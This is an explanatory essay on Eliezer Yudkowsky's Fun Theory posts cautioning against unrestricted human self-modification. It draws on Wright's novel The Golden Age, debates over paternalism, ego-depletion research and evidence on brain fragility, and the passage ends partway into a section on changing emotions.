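# Yudkowsky's Fun Theory caution against unrestricted self-modification

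## What the three posts say and where they come from

Fun Theory is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for the question of what would make a very good future worth living in, and for the blog posts in which he tried to answer it in December 2008 and January 2009. In three of the posts, he warned about self-modification, which means deliberately changing one's own mind by acting directly on the brain (or on its software, if the mind runs on a computer) rather than by learning. Yudkowsky wanted human minds to grow well past their present limits, but he argued that giving people immediate power to rewrite themselves would be dangerous, even in a future where everything else had gone right.

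### Yudkowsky and Overcoming Bias

In 2008 Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit he had co-founded. According to a profile on the Global Catastrophic Risks website, he worked there on extending decision theory, the formal study of how to choose, to agents that think about their own thinking and change their own source code. He was also a founding director of the World Transhumanist Association. Transhumanists think it is good to use technology to extend human lives and abilities beyond their present limits.

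Yudkowsky's main worry was superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human at nearly all kinds of thinking. He argued that smarter minds would build still smarter ones, in a feedback loop that the mathematician I. J. Good had named an "intelligence explosion". Whether the result was good for people would depend on the resulting system's goals. He called a superintelligent AI whose actions are good for people "friendly AI", and had published a long technical treatment of the idea, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, in 2001.

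The Fun Theory posts appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog started in November 2006 about how to move beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. A few dozen people contributed, but according to the blog's *About* page, most of the posts came from Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Early in 2009 Yudkowsky left for a new sister site, Less Wrong, which now hosts his old posts. By the time he wrote about self-modification, he had spent two years telling readers that people misjudge their own judgement, and he applies that lesson in part of his case for caution.

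According to time stamps on GreaterWrong, a mirror of Less Wrong, Yudkowsky posted *Devil's Offers* on 25 December 2008, *Growing Up is Hard* on 4 January 2009 and *Changing Emotions* on 5 January. He had opened December with *Recursive Self-Improvement* and *Hard Takeoff*, which discuss how fast an AI that rewrites itself might gain in ability, and he turned to Fun Theory on 17 December. Within five weeks, regular readers saw him argue that a machine might become far more capable by rewriting itself and warn that people should not hurry to try the same.

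### What Fun Theory was for

In an earlier version of the project, *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky (2002) asked how much fun there is in the universe, whether eternal life would be boring, and whether self-modification is incompatible with having fun at all. He asked the last question because he feared that a mind able to inspect and alter every part of itself ("autopotent", a term he took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom) might examine its own lowest level, see only mechanical repetition, and lose interest in everything. He suggested that such a mind could rewire itself so that viewing its own machinery would not bore it, and could attach its emotional drives to an endless supply of new problems.

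In 2002 he sounded relaxed about such rewiring. "There's no point in being too faithful to the human mode of existence," he wrote. He would rather not cross the line between re-engineering an emotion and deluding oneself, but he treated the re-engineering as a design decision that a mind could simply make. Seven years later he still thought emotions would have to change, but he had become much more worried about how anyone would manage it. He has since marked the 2002 page as obsolete and pointed readers to the later posts.

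In a post of 2 January 2009, Yudkowsky gave three reasons for doing Fun Theory. One was morale. If every picture of the future shows a place where nobody would want to live, people will not work to bring that future about, and critics of longer lives, among whom he named the bioethicist Leon Kass, will seem to have a point. George Orwell had complained that writers of utopias could not describe a condition that an ordinary person would actively want to be in, and the Less Wrong entry *Fun theory* makes the related point that a future of constant peace and rest, with every problem solved, soon looks unappealing. Another of Yudkowsky's reasons was that someone who says a good God would have made a better world ought to be able to describe one.

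The remaining reason is why someone planning a friendly AI would spend weeks on the subject. Yudkowsky held that a worthwhile life has many separate ingredients, among them challenge, novelty, individuality, self-awareness and felt happiness. He rejected the common assumption that any advanced mind would care about such things, and thought an AI with random goals would almost certainly fill the galaxy with nothing of value. The designer therefore has to know what the ingredients are, and also has to decide what a friendly AI should give the people it serves. The natural first answer is "whatever they ask for", including control over their own minds. Yudkowsky had once believed something close to that.

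### Three claims that stand or fall separately

In *Devil's Offers*, Yudkowsky argues that being offered dangerous power can harm people even when they are free to refuse it. He takes his example from John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*. In *Growing Up is Hard*, he argues that the human brain did not evolve to be upgraded, so a change that looks like an improvement may well break something. In *Changing Emotions*, he argues that a wrong change to a person's emotions may remove their wish to undo it.

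These claims lead to the same advice but rest on different kinds of fact. The claim about offers concerns temptation and choice. In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), which summarizes the series as tips for writers of utopian fiction, Yudkowsky illustrated this claim with a completely realistic virtual world and with very pleasurable, addictive drugs, neither of which is a brain upgrade. If neuroscientists found that the brain was far tougher than he thought and could take one enhancement after another without trouble, *Growing Up is Hard* would be wrong. But the argument in *Devil's Offers* would still hold, and might even be stronger, since an edit that works is more tempting than one that may drive the buyer mad.

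Suppose brains are as fragile as Yudkowsky feared and everyone has perfect self-control. The worry about temptation goes away, because nobody accepts an offer in a weak moment, but a patient, sober volunteer can still wreck a brain by editing it without understanding it.

The claim about emotions holds even without these two dangers. A person could choose an edit calmly, get exactly what they asked for, and come out with a healthy and stable mind, and the request could still have been a mistake. If it was, the only person in a position to complain now has different feelings and sees nothing wrong. The claim would fail if there were a way to restore the earlier self that did not depend on the new self's agreement, or some reason to think that people would still want to go back.

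The posts overlap more than the claims do. *Growing Up is Hard* also warns that a person's goals might shift gradually without the person noticing, a danger called value drift that is closely related to the argument about emotions. Much of *Changing Emotions* is about how much of a brain one would have to rewire. The dangers can also combine, and an attractive offer of a risky edit that the buyer will never want to reverse is worse than any one danger alone. But evidence against one claim is not evidence against the others, so anyone who wants to reject the whole caution has to answer each claim.

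### How the caution differs from bioconservatism

A warning against altering human minds sounds like the position of transhumanism's opponents. In *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, Bostrom (2005) called these opponents bioconservatives and described them as generally opposed to using technology to modify human nature, often because they think it would undermine human dignity. His leading example was Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics.

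Kass (2003), in *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, reasoned that anything powerful enough to enhance one system of the body is probably powerful enough to harm another, because the body is a complex and integrated whole. Yudkowsky says much the same about the brain. But Kass treated this point as a preliminary. "[T]he big issues have nothing to do with safety," he wrote, and he went on to ask what people should think of the new powers, assuming they work safely. For instance, it would matter to him if a woman said she loved him only because she had taken a drug that perfectly mimics falling in love. The drug in his example has no side effects, so he is objecting to its intended effect.

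If everyone had a method of enhancement that was safe, gradual and well understood, and that left people wanting what they would want on reflection, Yudkowsky would have no objections left and would presumably be among the first to use it. Kass would still have all of his. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Kass predicted that the final technical conquest of human nature would leave mankind "utterly enfeebled".

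Near the end of *Growing Up is Hard*, Yudkowsky wrote, "I am still a transhumanist," and added that he was not against being smarter or augmenting humans. *Changing Emotions* opens with a passage from Greg Bear's novel *Eon* about people who have given themselves emotions unknown to their ancestors, and Yudkowsky comments that he is "basically on board" with that as a desirable future. He did not think staying the same was an option in the long run, and he supposed that nobody wants to go on wanting chocolate-chip cookies until the last sun grows cold.

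Yudkowsky objected to haste and to certain ways of acquiring the power to modify oneself. In *31 Laws of Fun*, he advises people to get smarter no faster than they can absorb the new intelligence, and to prefer small cognitive changes to big ones. He also advised considering what a change to a mind's surroundings could achieve before changing the mind itself. He argued that someone who slowly becomes able to do a dangerous thing unaided has probably learned along the way what it does, whereas someone given the same ability has learned nothing. These cautions allow for very large change eventually, and in both January posts he wrote that he was not saying it could "never, ever be done".

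Yudkowsky also differs somewhat from other transhumanists. Bostrom agreed that not all change is progress and that some people might degrade themselves. He still defended morphological freedom, the claimed right to change one's own body and mind or to refuse such change, and held that a liberal democracy should normally limit it only when someone uses it to harm another person. He favored education and persuasion as remedies for bad choices. Yudkowsky's caution is about harm that people do to themselves, so Bostrom's rule would give him no grounds for interference. The rule does leave open whether anyone has a duty to supply the dangerous tools, which is the question *Devil's Offers* takes up.

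### Growing up as an adult problem

Yudkowsky sums up the difficulty in *Changing Emotions*: "growing up is a grownup-level problem". To change a mind safely, a person has to foresee how the change will affect the rest of that mind and judge whether the resulting person will be better by standards worth having. Both tasks seem to need more intelligence and wisdom than people now have, but greater intelligence and wisdom are among the main things people hope to get from the change.

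He saw two ways forward. One is to build a friendly AI with a clean design and let it work out a path that does not kill or replace the person following it. The other is for people to plunge ahead with modifying their own brains and hope to grow faster than their problems do. He thought neither avoided the difficulty, because building such an AI correctly is itself a task for a wiser species than ours. He compared the risks in *Growing Up is Hard*. Building an AI requires precise knowledge in advance, while human enhancement has at least some chance of succeeding by trial and error. But a failed AI would mostly just kill everyone, while a failed enhancement might produce insane minds with godlike power over everyone else. He added that he was predicting all this from his current understanding and had not observed any of it.

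The circle does not prove that safe self-modification is impossible. Children also lack adult judgement, and most of them acquire it. But they develop along a course that evolution has tested over thousands of generations, watched by adults who have already been through it. No one has been through the kind of growth that Yudkowsky had in mind, and he insisted that no natural path toward it exists. People may also be able to escape the circle gradually, because a small change requires only enough wisdom to judge that change, and a person who gets it right may be slightly better placed to judge the next. This works only if the steps are small, people can tell good results from bad ones, and they can still reverse the bad ones. Immediate and unrestricted power over one's own mind guarantees none of these conditions.

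## How an offer can harm the person who receives it

An offer cannot hurt an idealized agent that is free to turn it down, and it may seem that the same is true of a person. An idealized agent always takes the best option it has, so a set of options is worth as much to it as the best one in the set. Adding an option can raise that value or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. If the agent is doing X and someone offers Y, which is worse, it goes on doing X.

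Yudkowsky accepted this rule in *Harmful Options*, the post just before *Devil's Offers*, but it holds only for an agent that knows what each option is worth, can compare the options without time or effort, and gets as much out of X when Y is available as when it isn't. He argued that people don't meet these conditions.

Comparing options takes effort, even for a computer. Yudkowsky remarked that one could write an unbeatable chess program in a single line if its only legal move were the winning one. People also regret the options they pass up. The psychologist Barry Schwartz popularized this point in *The Paradox of Choice*, which Yudkowsky said he had not read, though he knew some of the research. A loss hurts people roughly two to two and a half times as much as an equal gain pleases them. A diner who picks one dessert from a menu of fourteen gives up thirteen, compared with just one on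 a menu of two. Refusing may be tiring too. Yudkowsky recalled an experiment in which people who turned down a cookie did worse on later mental tests than people who ate it or never saw one.

His example closest to self-modification is a computer game with a long, difficult route to the goal and an always-visible corridor that bypasses every enemy and gives the same rewards. A player who resolves never to use the corridor may still enjoy each fight less because it is there. Similarly, someone who spends years learning to control a bad temper might find the effort less satisfying if a machine could remove the temper in an afternoon. One commenter described a mild version of this problem in *Skyrim*, which lets players lower the difficulty at any time. The temptation to do so after every hard battle detracted from the game, but the commenter still found the harder setting more satisfying overall.

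These are the costs of an offer that the person declines. *Devil's Offers* is mainly about offers that people accept.

### Life in the Golden Oecumene

Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, which the post draws on, is set in a far-future society called the Golden Oecumene, where superintelligent machines (Sophotechs) will rewrite an adult's memories, moods or beliefs on request. The law forbids no peaceful activity, so nobody may stop an adult from wrecking their own mind, or repair it afterwards without their permission.

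When the hero, Phaethon, comes of age at seventy-five, his father Helion warns him that he will now have godlike powers but only human passions. He will be tempted both to indulge his weaknesses and to cut them out by sudden mental surgery. A good man can delete his own judgement in one rash moment, and everyone else must then watch without intervening.

Helion had watched this happen to his best friend, Hyacinth. The two once exchanged personalities for a year and a day, and afterwards both claimed to be Helion. When Hyacinth lost the dispute, he moved into a simulation in which he had won it, rewrote his memory to match, and filtered his senses to remove any evidence to the contrary. As his money ran out, he sold his backup copies and then parts of his intelligence. The Sophotechs could have restored him in a moment by erasing the false memories, but they needed his consent, and he died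 believing that he was rich and healthy and that nothing was wrong.

Yudkowsky asked whether the best future people could reach is one where "one moment of weakness is enough to betray you". His argument assumes that the temptation is strong and always present, that giving in is irreversible, and that human choice is unreliable. Together, these premises imply that even a sensible person who lives long enough will probably come to harm. He added that someone strong enough to refuse forever might not want to need that strength at every moment.

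The novel supports some of these premises better than others. Wright's characters can hide the offers from themselves. When Phaethon turns off his sensory filter, advertisements crowd around him and urge him to try false memories and stimulants, just once, for free. When he turns it back on, they vanish. Helion's school withholds the full powers until a candidate passes an examination of sanity and honesty, which most people fail at least once. Hyacinth came to ruin through many steps over a long time, and he could have reversed any of them if he had been able to see his situation. The irreversibility did more damage than the rashness, and it came partly from the edits and partly from a law that forbade anyone to help.

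The Oecumene uses boycotts as a substitute for force. According to the appendices to the *Golden Age Trilogy*, its government has no power to help people in difficulty, and a private body, the College of Hortators, uses boycotts to uphold shared values. Helion believes in this system because the Hortators ruled that he was the real Helion. But a boycott would not work on Hyacinth, because he had edited his senses so that he would not notice it.

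### How small chances add up

The posts contain no numbers, but an invented example shows why the length of a life matters. Suppose a person has a 1 in 100,000 chance each day of giving in to a ruinous offer. If *p* is the daily chance and *n* is the number of days, the chance of giving in at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That is about 31% over 100 years and about 97% over 1,000 years. To keep the thousand-year risk below 1%, the daily chance would have to be no more than about 1 in 36 million.

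The results depend heavily on the assumptions that each day is independent of the others, that the chance of giving in never changes, and that the offer always remains open. If people learn, so that the daily chance falls steadily by half every 50 years, the total risk over an endless life is only about 23%. The results also change if people differ from one another. Suppose nine people in ten would never give in and the tenth has a daily chance of 1 in 10,000. The average is still 1 in 100,000, but after 1,000 years about 10% of the population has given in, rather than 97%. The argument therefore shows that a society of very long-lived people cannot ignore a temptation merely because almost everyone resists it on almost every day, though it does not show that nearly everyone in such a society will eventually give in.

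### Does resisting wear people out?

The experiment that Yudkowsky half remembered is probably the radish study by Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (1998), in *Ego Depletion*. In the study, 67 hungry students sat in a room that smelled of fresh baking. Some had to eat radishes and leave the chocolate and cookies alone, some could eat the sweets, and a control group saw no food. All of them then worked on geometric puzzles that, unknown to them, had no solution. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes on average, against 19 minutes for the chocolate eaters and 21 for the control group. Baumeister's team concluded that self-control draws on a limited supply, and called the reduction of that supply ego depletion. The experimenters told the students what to eat, whereas in Yudkowsky's version the students declined freely.

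If the effect were real, each refusal would leave a person less able to refuse the next time, which would make a permanent offer much worse. For a while the evidence looked strong. In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) recalled that their earlier meta-analysis had found a medium-sized effect of 0.62 standard deviations. But they noted that another team's estimate was close to zero after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects.

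Hagger and Chatzisarantis then organized a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. In the tiring version of the first task, people pressed a button for words containing the letter "e", except when another vowel stood next to it. In the easy version, they pressed it for every word with an "e". The two groups did about equally well on a later test of self-control, differing by only 0.04 standard deviations. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected that the task may not have tired anyone. In the original version, people first got into the habit of crossing out every "e" and then had to override it. The replication dropped the habit-forming step. According to *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister and his colleague Kathleen Vohs also complained about the procedure and called the choice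 of a mostly untested one "foolish".

This objection does not explain the other failures. Lurquin, Michaelson and colleagues (*No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences*, 2016) used one of the most common tiring tasks, registered their analysis in advance, and found no effect either. Vohs herself then led a larger test of 3,531 people in 36 laboratories (*A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, 2021). The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, which was not distinguishable from zero, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of the predicted size. Resisting a temptation for a few minutes in a laboratory probably does little or nothing to weaken people's self-control, but nobody has tested the effect of resisting the same offer for a century.

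The evidence that having too many choices harms people is more mixed. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants and found an average effect of practically zero, though results varied widely. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *Choice Overload*, analyzed 99 results from about 7,200 people and found that large selections cause trouble under some conditions, such as when the options are complex or people do not know what they want. Both conditions would probably apply to someone choosing among brain edits. But these experiments mostly concern ordinary goods such as jam and chocolate, and show at most that people are less happy with their choices or put off choosing.

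The argument in *Devil's Offers* depends on neither effect. The lapse calculation assumes that refusing today doesn't make refusing tomorrow harder, and a single offer can ruin someone if it is tempting enough. The case in *Harmful Options* is weakened, because part of it is that every refusal uses up mental energy. The premise that human choice is unreliable rests on other evidence, such as the history of addiction.

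One clinical case comes close to Yudkowsky's worry. *Compulsive Thalamic Self-Stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode deep in her brain to treat chronic pain. The current also produced erotic sensations, and she could adjust it herself. She came to use it all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. At times she begged her relatives to take the device away, but soon afterwards she demanded it back. This is a single case, reported because it was unusual, so we can't infer from it how common such behavior would be. But it shows that a person can lose control over her use of a fairly crude device that nobody designed to be tempting, even when she can see what it is doing to her.

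### Phaethon's answer

The obvious objection, based on autonomy, is that adults have a right to run their own lives, even if that means taking such risks. Phaethon makes this objection in the novel when he tells his father that he cannot be a child and an adult at once, and that a man who is free to succeed must also be free to make mistakes.

The Sophotech that serves Phaethon's family tells him that if machines could overrule people for their own good, each life would in effect belong to the machines, and the person living it would be only a trustee. It argues that people might then value their lives less and take greater risks with them. This is a guess about psychology, and it would matter less if the machines overruled people only on a few irreversible acts.

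The classic source for Phaethon's view is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. Mill thought that people usually know their own interests better than anyone who might interfere, and that humanity learns how to live when people try different ways of living. But he allowed exceptions that bear on self-modification. He would let a passer-by seize someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn them, because the person does not want to fall into the river. He also thought that nobody should be able to sell themselves into slavery, since the sale uses freedom to give up freedom permanently. An edit that removes the ability to reconsider looks much like that sale.

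In *Harm to Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg sorted such cases by how voluntary the choice is. Paternalism means limiting a person's choices for their own good, without their consent. Soft paternalism allows this only to stop a choice that is not really the person's own, for example because of ignorance, drunkenness or passing distress, or to delay a choice long enough to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism also allows it when a competent adult knows the risks and has made up their mind. A soft paternalist could make Helion's rash young man wait. They could also have questioned whether Hyacinth's later decisions were voluntary, since those decisions rested on false beliefs he could no longer correct.

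Phaethon's wife Daphne is a harder case. She could not face either sharing his exile or betraying him, so she had the Sophotechs put her into a permanent dream. She drew up a will and made no provision for anyone to wake her. Soft paternalism might have justified a delay if grief had overwhelmed her, but if she had thought the decision through, only hard paternalism could have justified keeping her awake.

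The transhumanist Anders Sandberg gave the best-known defense of a right to self-modification in *Morphological Freedom* (2001). He derived this right from the right to life and the pursuit of happiness. People need their bodies to live and flourish, so they need control over them, including the freedom to change them. Sandberg also worried about societies that press everyone, disabled people included, toward one standard body. A government that can forbid bad edits might also claim the power to impose good ones. But he described morphological freedom as a negative right, which means that others must not interfere with people who exercise it but have no duty to help them.

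### Gifts, sales and powers people grow into

Yudkowsky's reply to the autonomy objection depends on the same difference between interfering and declining to help. He thought a mind that kept getting smarter would eventually become able to edit itself, and that preventing this "might take some twisting". He thought it was different for a superintelligence to "descend from above" and hand that power to someone who could not have acquired it, and he named the post for offers rather than choices to mark the difference. He placed the sale of dangerous powers in a market somewhere between the two. He pointed out that nobody calls gravity a tyrant for keeping people on the ground without their consent, since anyone who works hard enough can build a spaceship.

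This answers Phaethon up to a point, since someone who declines to sell him a brain edit has not treated him as a child. But how much a refusal matters depends on whether the person can go elsewhere. When a pharmacist will not stock a drug, customers can buy it at another shop. If the same pharmacist owned every shop and laboratory in the world, the refusal would amount to a ban. A superintelligence with enough control over the future would be in that position. Refusing also leaves a person in lasting misery, whom a safe edit would cure, to suffer until they can perform the edit themselves.

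In a market, refusing to offer something cannot be cleanly separated from forbidding it, because stopping a sale means interfering with two willing adults. Mill discussed a similar problem with poisons, which have legitimate uses. He opposed a ban but accepted warning labels and a register of buyers. These measures help buyers who do not know what they are getting, but they would do little for Portenoy's patient, who knew very well.

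People can also be tempted to misuse a power they have grown into. Once a mind can edit itself, the option is present every day, however it gained the ability, so small daily chances of misuse again add up. Growing into a power makes people safer only if what they learn on the way also makes them less likely to misuse it, as in the example where the daily chance falls by half every 50 years. Yudkowsky hoped that people would be wise enough by then. One commenter on *Devil's Offers* doubted it, arguing that knowing how to change a brain is easier than knowing how to fix one that has gone wrong.

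### Binding oneself in advance

Self-binding, or limiting one's own future choices in advance, seems to offer protection without paternalism. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and live. James Miller, another commenter, pointed out that Wright's novel already contains an equivalent. Under a "Werewolf Contract", a person appoints a guardian who may use force to keep them away from addictions and harmful edits, so one sensible decision would protect them in every later moment of weakness.

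Yudkowsky asked what gives a past self the right to coerce a later one, and whether a Christian should be able to sign a contract that lets the church reconvert them if they ever lose their faith. He argued that if the law enforces only some of these contracts, someone has already decided which states of mind are bad, and the law might as well forbid those directly. Miller replied that his rationality varies, and that over an endless life he will almost certainly be much less rational at some hour than he is today. He also thought it impractical to list every bad state of mind in advance, whereas a guardian can judge the actual situation. Miller's answer works well for short lapses, but less well when someone has changed their mind slowly and for good reasons, because the later self may then be the wiser one.

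Some people who need such a contract will refuse to sign it. In the novel, Phaethon asks whether his father, Helion, is suggesting that he sign one. Helion says no, then adds that perhaps his son should, and cannot meet his eye. When Phaethon asks whether Helion would sign one himself, Helion only gives him a look of haughty pride, and neither of them signs. Yudkowsky thought many real people would be just as foolish, and that it would be cruel to let them suffer horribly for it.

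Others proposed a waiting period, which would hurt people's pride less. One suggestion was to require anyone who wants a drastic edit to keep wanting it for ten hours without a break. In the illustrative calculation, if only one lapse in a hundred outlasted the wait, the risk over 1,000 years would fall from 97% to under 4%. If half did, it would still be about 84%. So a delay helps a great deal against sudden impulses but little against lasting despair or a craving that returns every day. A guardian can hold out longer, but must be willing to keep refusing. Portenoy's patient tried to have her family keep the device from her, but they gave it back when she demanded it.

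Self-binding can also make a mistake permanent. Before Daphne entered her dream, she arranged that if she ever woke, she would believe the real world was the illusion, and her instructions forbade anyone to remove that belief unasked. Phaethon argues and begs beside her coffin for hours. The Sophotech in charge will not wake her because it respects her earlier wishes, and a Werewolf Contract relies on the same kind of respect.

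## Why changing a human brain or its emotions may go wrong

These safeguards would not help someone whose carefully chosen edit had unexpected effects. In *Growing Up is Hard*, Yudkowsky argued that such effects are likely because each part of the human brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are. A mutation spread if it worked in existing brains, regardless of whether it would also have worked in a brain with, say, a frontal cortex twice as large.

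Yudkowsky granted that human brains have survived billions of trials over thousands of generations. But testing makes a system robust only under the conditions tested. Brains can lose a neuron without trouble because all brains lose neurons. Natural selection sometimes produces a solution that also works in conditions no ancestor met, but nobody can count on that.

### Williams syndrome and psychosis

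Yudkowsky took his first example from *The Symbolic Species*, a book by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. People with Williams syndrome, who lack a stretch of chromosome 7, are extremely sociable and as children show little fear of strangers. They struggle with arithmetic and shapes but talk well. Deacon thought that the back of their cortex had shrunk while the front had not, so that signals from the front, including some social emotions, outweighed the rest. The frontal cortex grew during human evolution, but Yudkowsky offered the syndrome as a warning against assuming that enlarging it further would make a person smarter. A brain with too much frontal cortex for its other parts may work badly.

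Later research supports Deacon's description of the anatomy better than his explanation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Williams syndrome from a neurodevelopmental perspective*, report that the brains of people with the syndrome are 10–15% smaller than normal, and that regions toward the back are small even for a brain of that size. But the front differs too. Wilder, Hanson and colleagues (2018), in *Decreased Neuron Density and Increased Glia Density in the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, counted cells in a frontal region involved in social behavior, comparing seven brains of people with the syndrome to seven matched brains. In the adults with the syndrome, neurons in the outer layers were 17% less dense, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Wilder's team suspect that the frontal cortex fails to restrain the urge to approach people, which is nearly the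 opposite of Deacon's idea that its signals are too strong.

Yudkowsky also wrote that people with Williams syndrome often speak early, but according to *Early Communicative Development in Williams Syndrome*, they say their first words from about 22 months, compared with 9 to 12 months in other children. Their speech is good relative to their other abilities, and their average IQ is between 50 and 60.

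The syndrome is a poor model of an upgrade such as a slightly larger frontal cortex in a healthy adult. It results from the loss of 26 to 28 genes, which affects the heart and face as well as the brain, and does so from the start of development. But it does show that one genetic change can alter sociability, anxiety and spatial skill together, as one would expect if the parts of the brain depend on each other.

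His other example was psychosis, which he described as a general way for brains to fail, much as fever is a general sign of illness. He thought a slight chemical imbalance in the brain could cause it. The first claim is well supported. *Initial physical health assessment for psychosis in Australia and New Zealand* lists 84 physical disorders that may produce psychotic symptoms, most of them rare. *Severe Sleep Deprivation Causes Hallucinations and a Gradual Progression Toward Psychosis*, a review of 21 studies, found that hallucinations and other misperceptions begin after 24 hours awake and that acute psychosis sets in by the fifth day.

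The idea that a slight chemical imbalance causes schizophrenia now looks too simple. Researchers find signs of excess dopamine production in people having a first psychotic episode, but *Resolving the heterogeneity of dopamine subsystems dysfunction in schizophrenia* describes an illness in which several chemical systems interact with genes, environment and development. The list of 84 disorders also contains evidence that brains are fairly tough. Only about 6% of people with epilepsy and 4% of people with multiple sclerosis develop psychosis, although both diseases disrupt the brain directly. Many psychoses with a physical cause clear up once doctors treat the cause, according to *Autoimmune neuropsychiatric disorders manifesting with psychosis*.

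One commenter told Yudkowsky that robustness is a basic feature of living systems, and that a system which resists accidental disturbance will also resist deliberate improvement. If so, many brain edits would have little effect, a much less harmful failure than madness.

### Six changes in a row

Yudkowsky argued that even if the first change to a brain works, later ones may fail. Suppose that each of six changes has a 90% chance of being safe, independently of the others. The chance that all six are safe is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Yudkowsky expected the odds to get worse with each step, because every change takes the brain further from the conditions its parts evolved for and may use up some of its tolerance for change. If the chance starts at 90% and falls by five percentage points each time, the chance that all six are safe is only about 21%. These numbers are illustrative, since Yudkowsky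 gave none and nobody has had six brain upgrades from which to estimate them.

In the calculation, every failure is final. Suppose instead that people test each change, catch nine failures in ten, undo them and try again. Then only about 1% of the changes they keep are bad, and the chance that all six are good is about 94%. Most of the danger therefore comes from failures that people cannot detect or reverse.

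Yudkowsky expected plenty of failures in changing a human brain. Some kinds of madness might take a long time to show. He also thought that restoring an earlier backup would mean killing or suspending the person who had made the failed change, though a commenter compared being restored to losing a day. Value drift would be the hardest failure to catch, because someone whose goals had shifted slightly could pass every test of memory and reasoning and would report feeling fine.

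### Why evolution has not already done it

As a teenager, Yudkowsky (1996) proposed a rule about such upgrades in *Algernon's Law*: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." He named it after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*. He reasoned that if a simple mutation made people much smarter without any drawbacks, it would have spread already.

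At the time, Yudkowsky treated the rule mainly as something for engineers to get around. He suggested using implants to keep one emotion permanently active, so that the brain would devote more neurons to the abilities that emotion calls on. He planned to test this on chimpanzees and then "wire up the kids", with their informed consent. In a 2009 comment on his own post, he called this period his "wild and reckless youth".

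*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) turned the same thought into a practical test, which is to ask, before trying an enhancement, why humans have not already evolved it. Yudkowsky cited the idea in *Growing Up is Hard*, using the example of drugs that improve memory by raising the brain chemical acetylcholine. If more acetylcholine had no drawbacks, the brain would presumably make more already.

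A proposed change passes the test if there is a good explanation for why evolution has not already made it. Conditions may have changed since the trait evolved. People may also want something that does not help them leave descendants, such as contraception. Or evolution may have been unable to make the change, perhaps because every intermediate step was harmful or there was too little time. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) gives the example of a recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1%. It takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years at 25 years a generation, to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it.

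Several of Yudkowsky's commenters argued that conditions have changed since the human brain evolved. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and a baby's head must fit through its mother's pelvis. Plentiful food and Caesarean sections have relaxed both limits, so a treatment that made the brain slightly larger or made it use slightly more energy could pass the test. This is a good answer to Algernon's Law, but it only partly answers the argument about interdependent parts, because it explains why humans lack a larger brain without showing that the existing parts would work well in one. Bostrom and Sandberg warn that an intervention that passes may still have unrelated side effects.

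Hanson commented that a brain should keep working if every part ran faster by the same proportion, which would avoid mismatched parts. He also thought it a good bet to enlarge every part in proportion and then search for better relative sizes. Another commenter replied that neurons keep time in their own ways, without a single shared clock, and that a faster brain might have trouble learning to connect events in a world still running at the old speed. That problem seems manageable for a mind running on a computer, because its simulated surroundings could speed up too.

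Enlarging every part of a human brain equally might leave it short of connections. According to *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, takes up about a tenth of a rodent's brain but half of a human's. Bigger brains therefore seem to need proportionally more wiring.

Genetics offers more direct evidence about hidden drawbacks. Savage, Jansen and colleagues (2018), in *Genome-wide association meta-analysis in 269,867 individuals*, found that variants associated with higher intelligence tended to go with a lower risk of Alzheimer's disease, attention deficit disorder and schizophrenia, but a higher risk of autism. There is no sign of a general drawback to higher intelligence within the normal human range, though individual variants can still involve tradeoffs. Bostrom and colleagues mention a version of the apolipoprotein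 E gene that protects children against diarrhea and may help early brain development, but raises the risk of Alzheimer's later.

Much larger gains would take people outside that range. Existing genetic scores explain about a ninth of the variation in IQ, or slightly more. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* estimates that a genome ten standard deviations above average on such a score would raise IQ by 10 × √(1/9), or about 3.3 standard deviations (50 points). This assumes that effects measured in ordinary genomes will keep adding up in a genome unlike any that has ever existed. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that people should not expect this sort of thing to work.

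### Yudkowsky's change of emphasis

In 2009, Yudkowsky was annoyed by people who asked why nobody would "just augment humans instead of building AI", because he expected augmentation to be "a desperate race against madness". He has since come to favor enhancing human intelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares called for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence and suggested smarter humans as a possible way forward afterwards.

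He has changed which path he would take first, apparently because he now thinks much worse of the alternative. He can still believe everything he wrote about fragile brains. Even in 2009 he allowed that human enhancement, unlike AI, might succeed by trial and error. He was also objecting to people who wanted to become a hundred times as smart in one step. Children born with favorable combinations of existing human genes would be much closer to conditions that natural selection has tested, and they would not have modified themselves.

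### Changing sex as a worked example

Even an edit that leaves the brain healthy may go wrong if it changes what the person feels. Yudkowsky wrote *Changing Emotions* partly in response to a man on a transhumanist mailing list who had talked about making a female but "otherwise identical" copy of himself. Yudkowsky doubted that such a copy was possible and went through what the change would involve.

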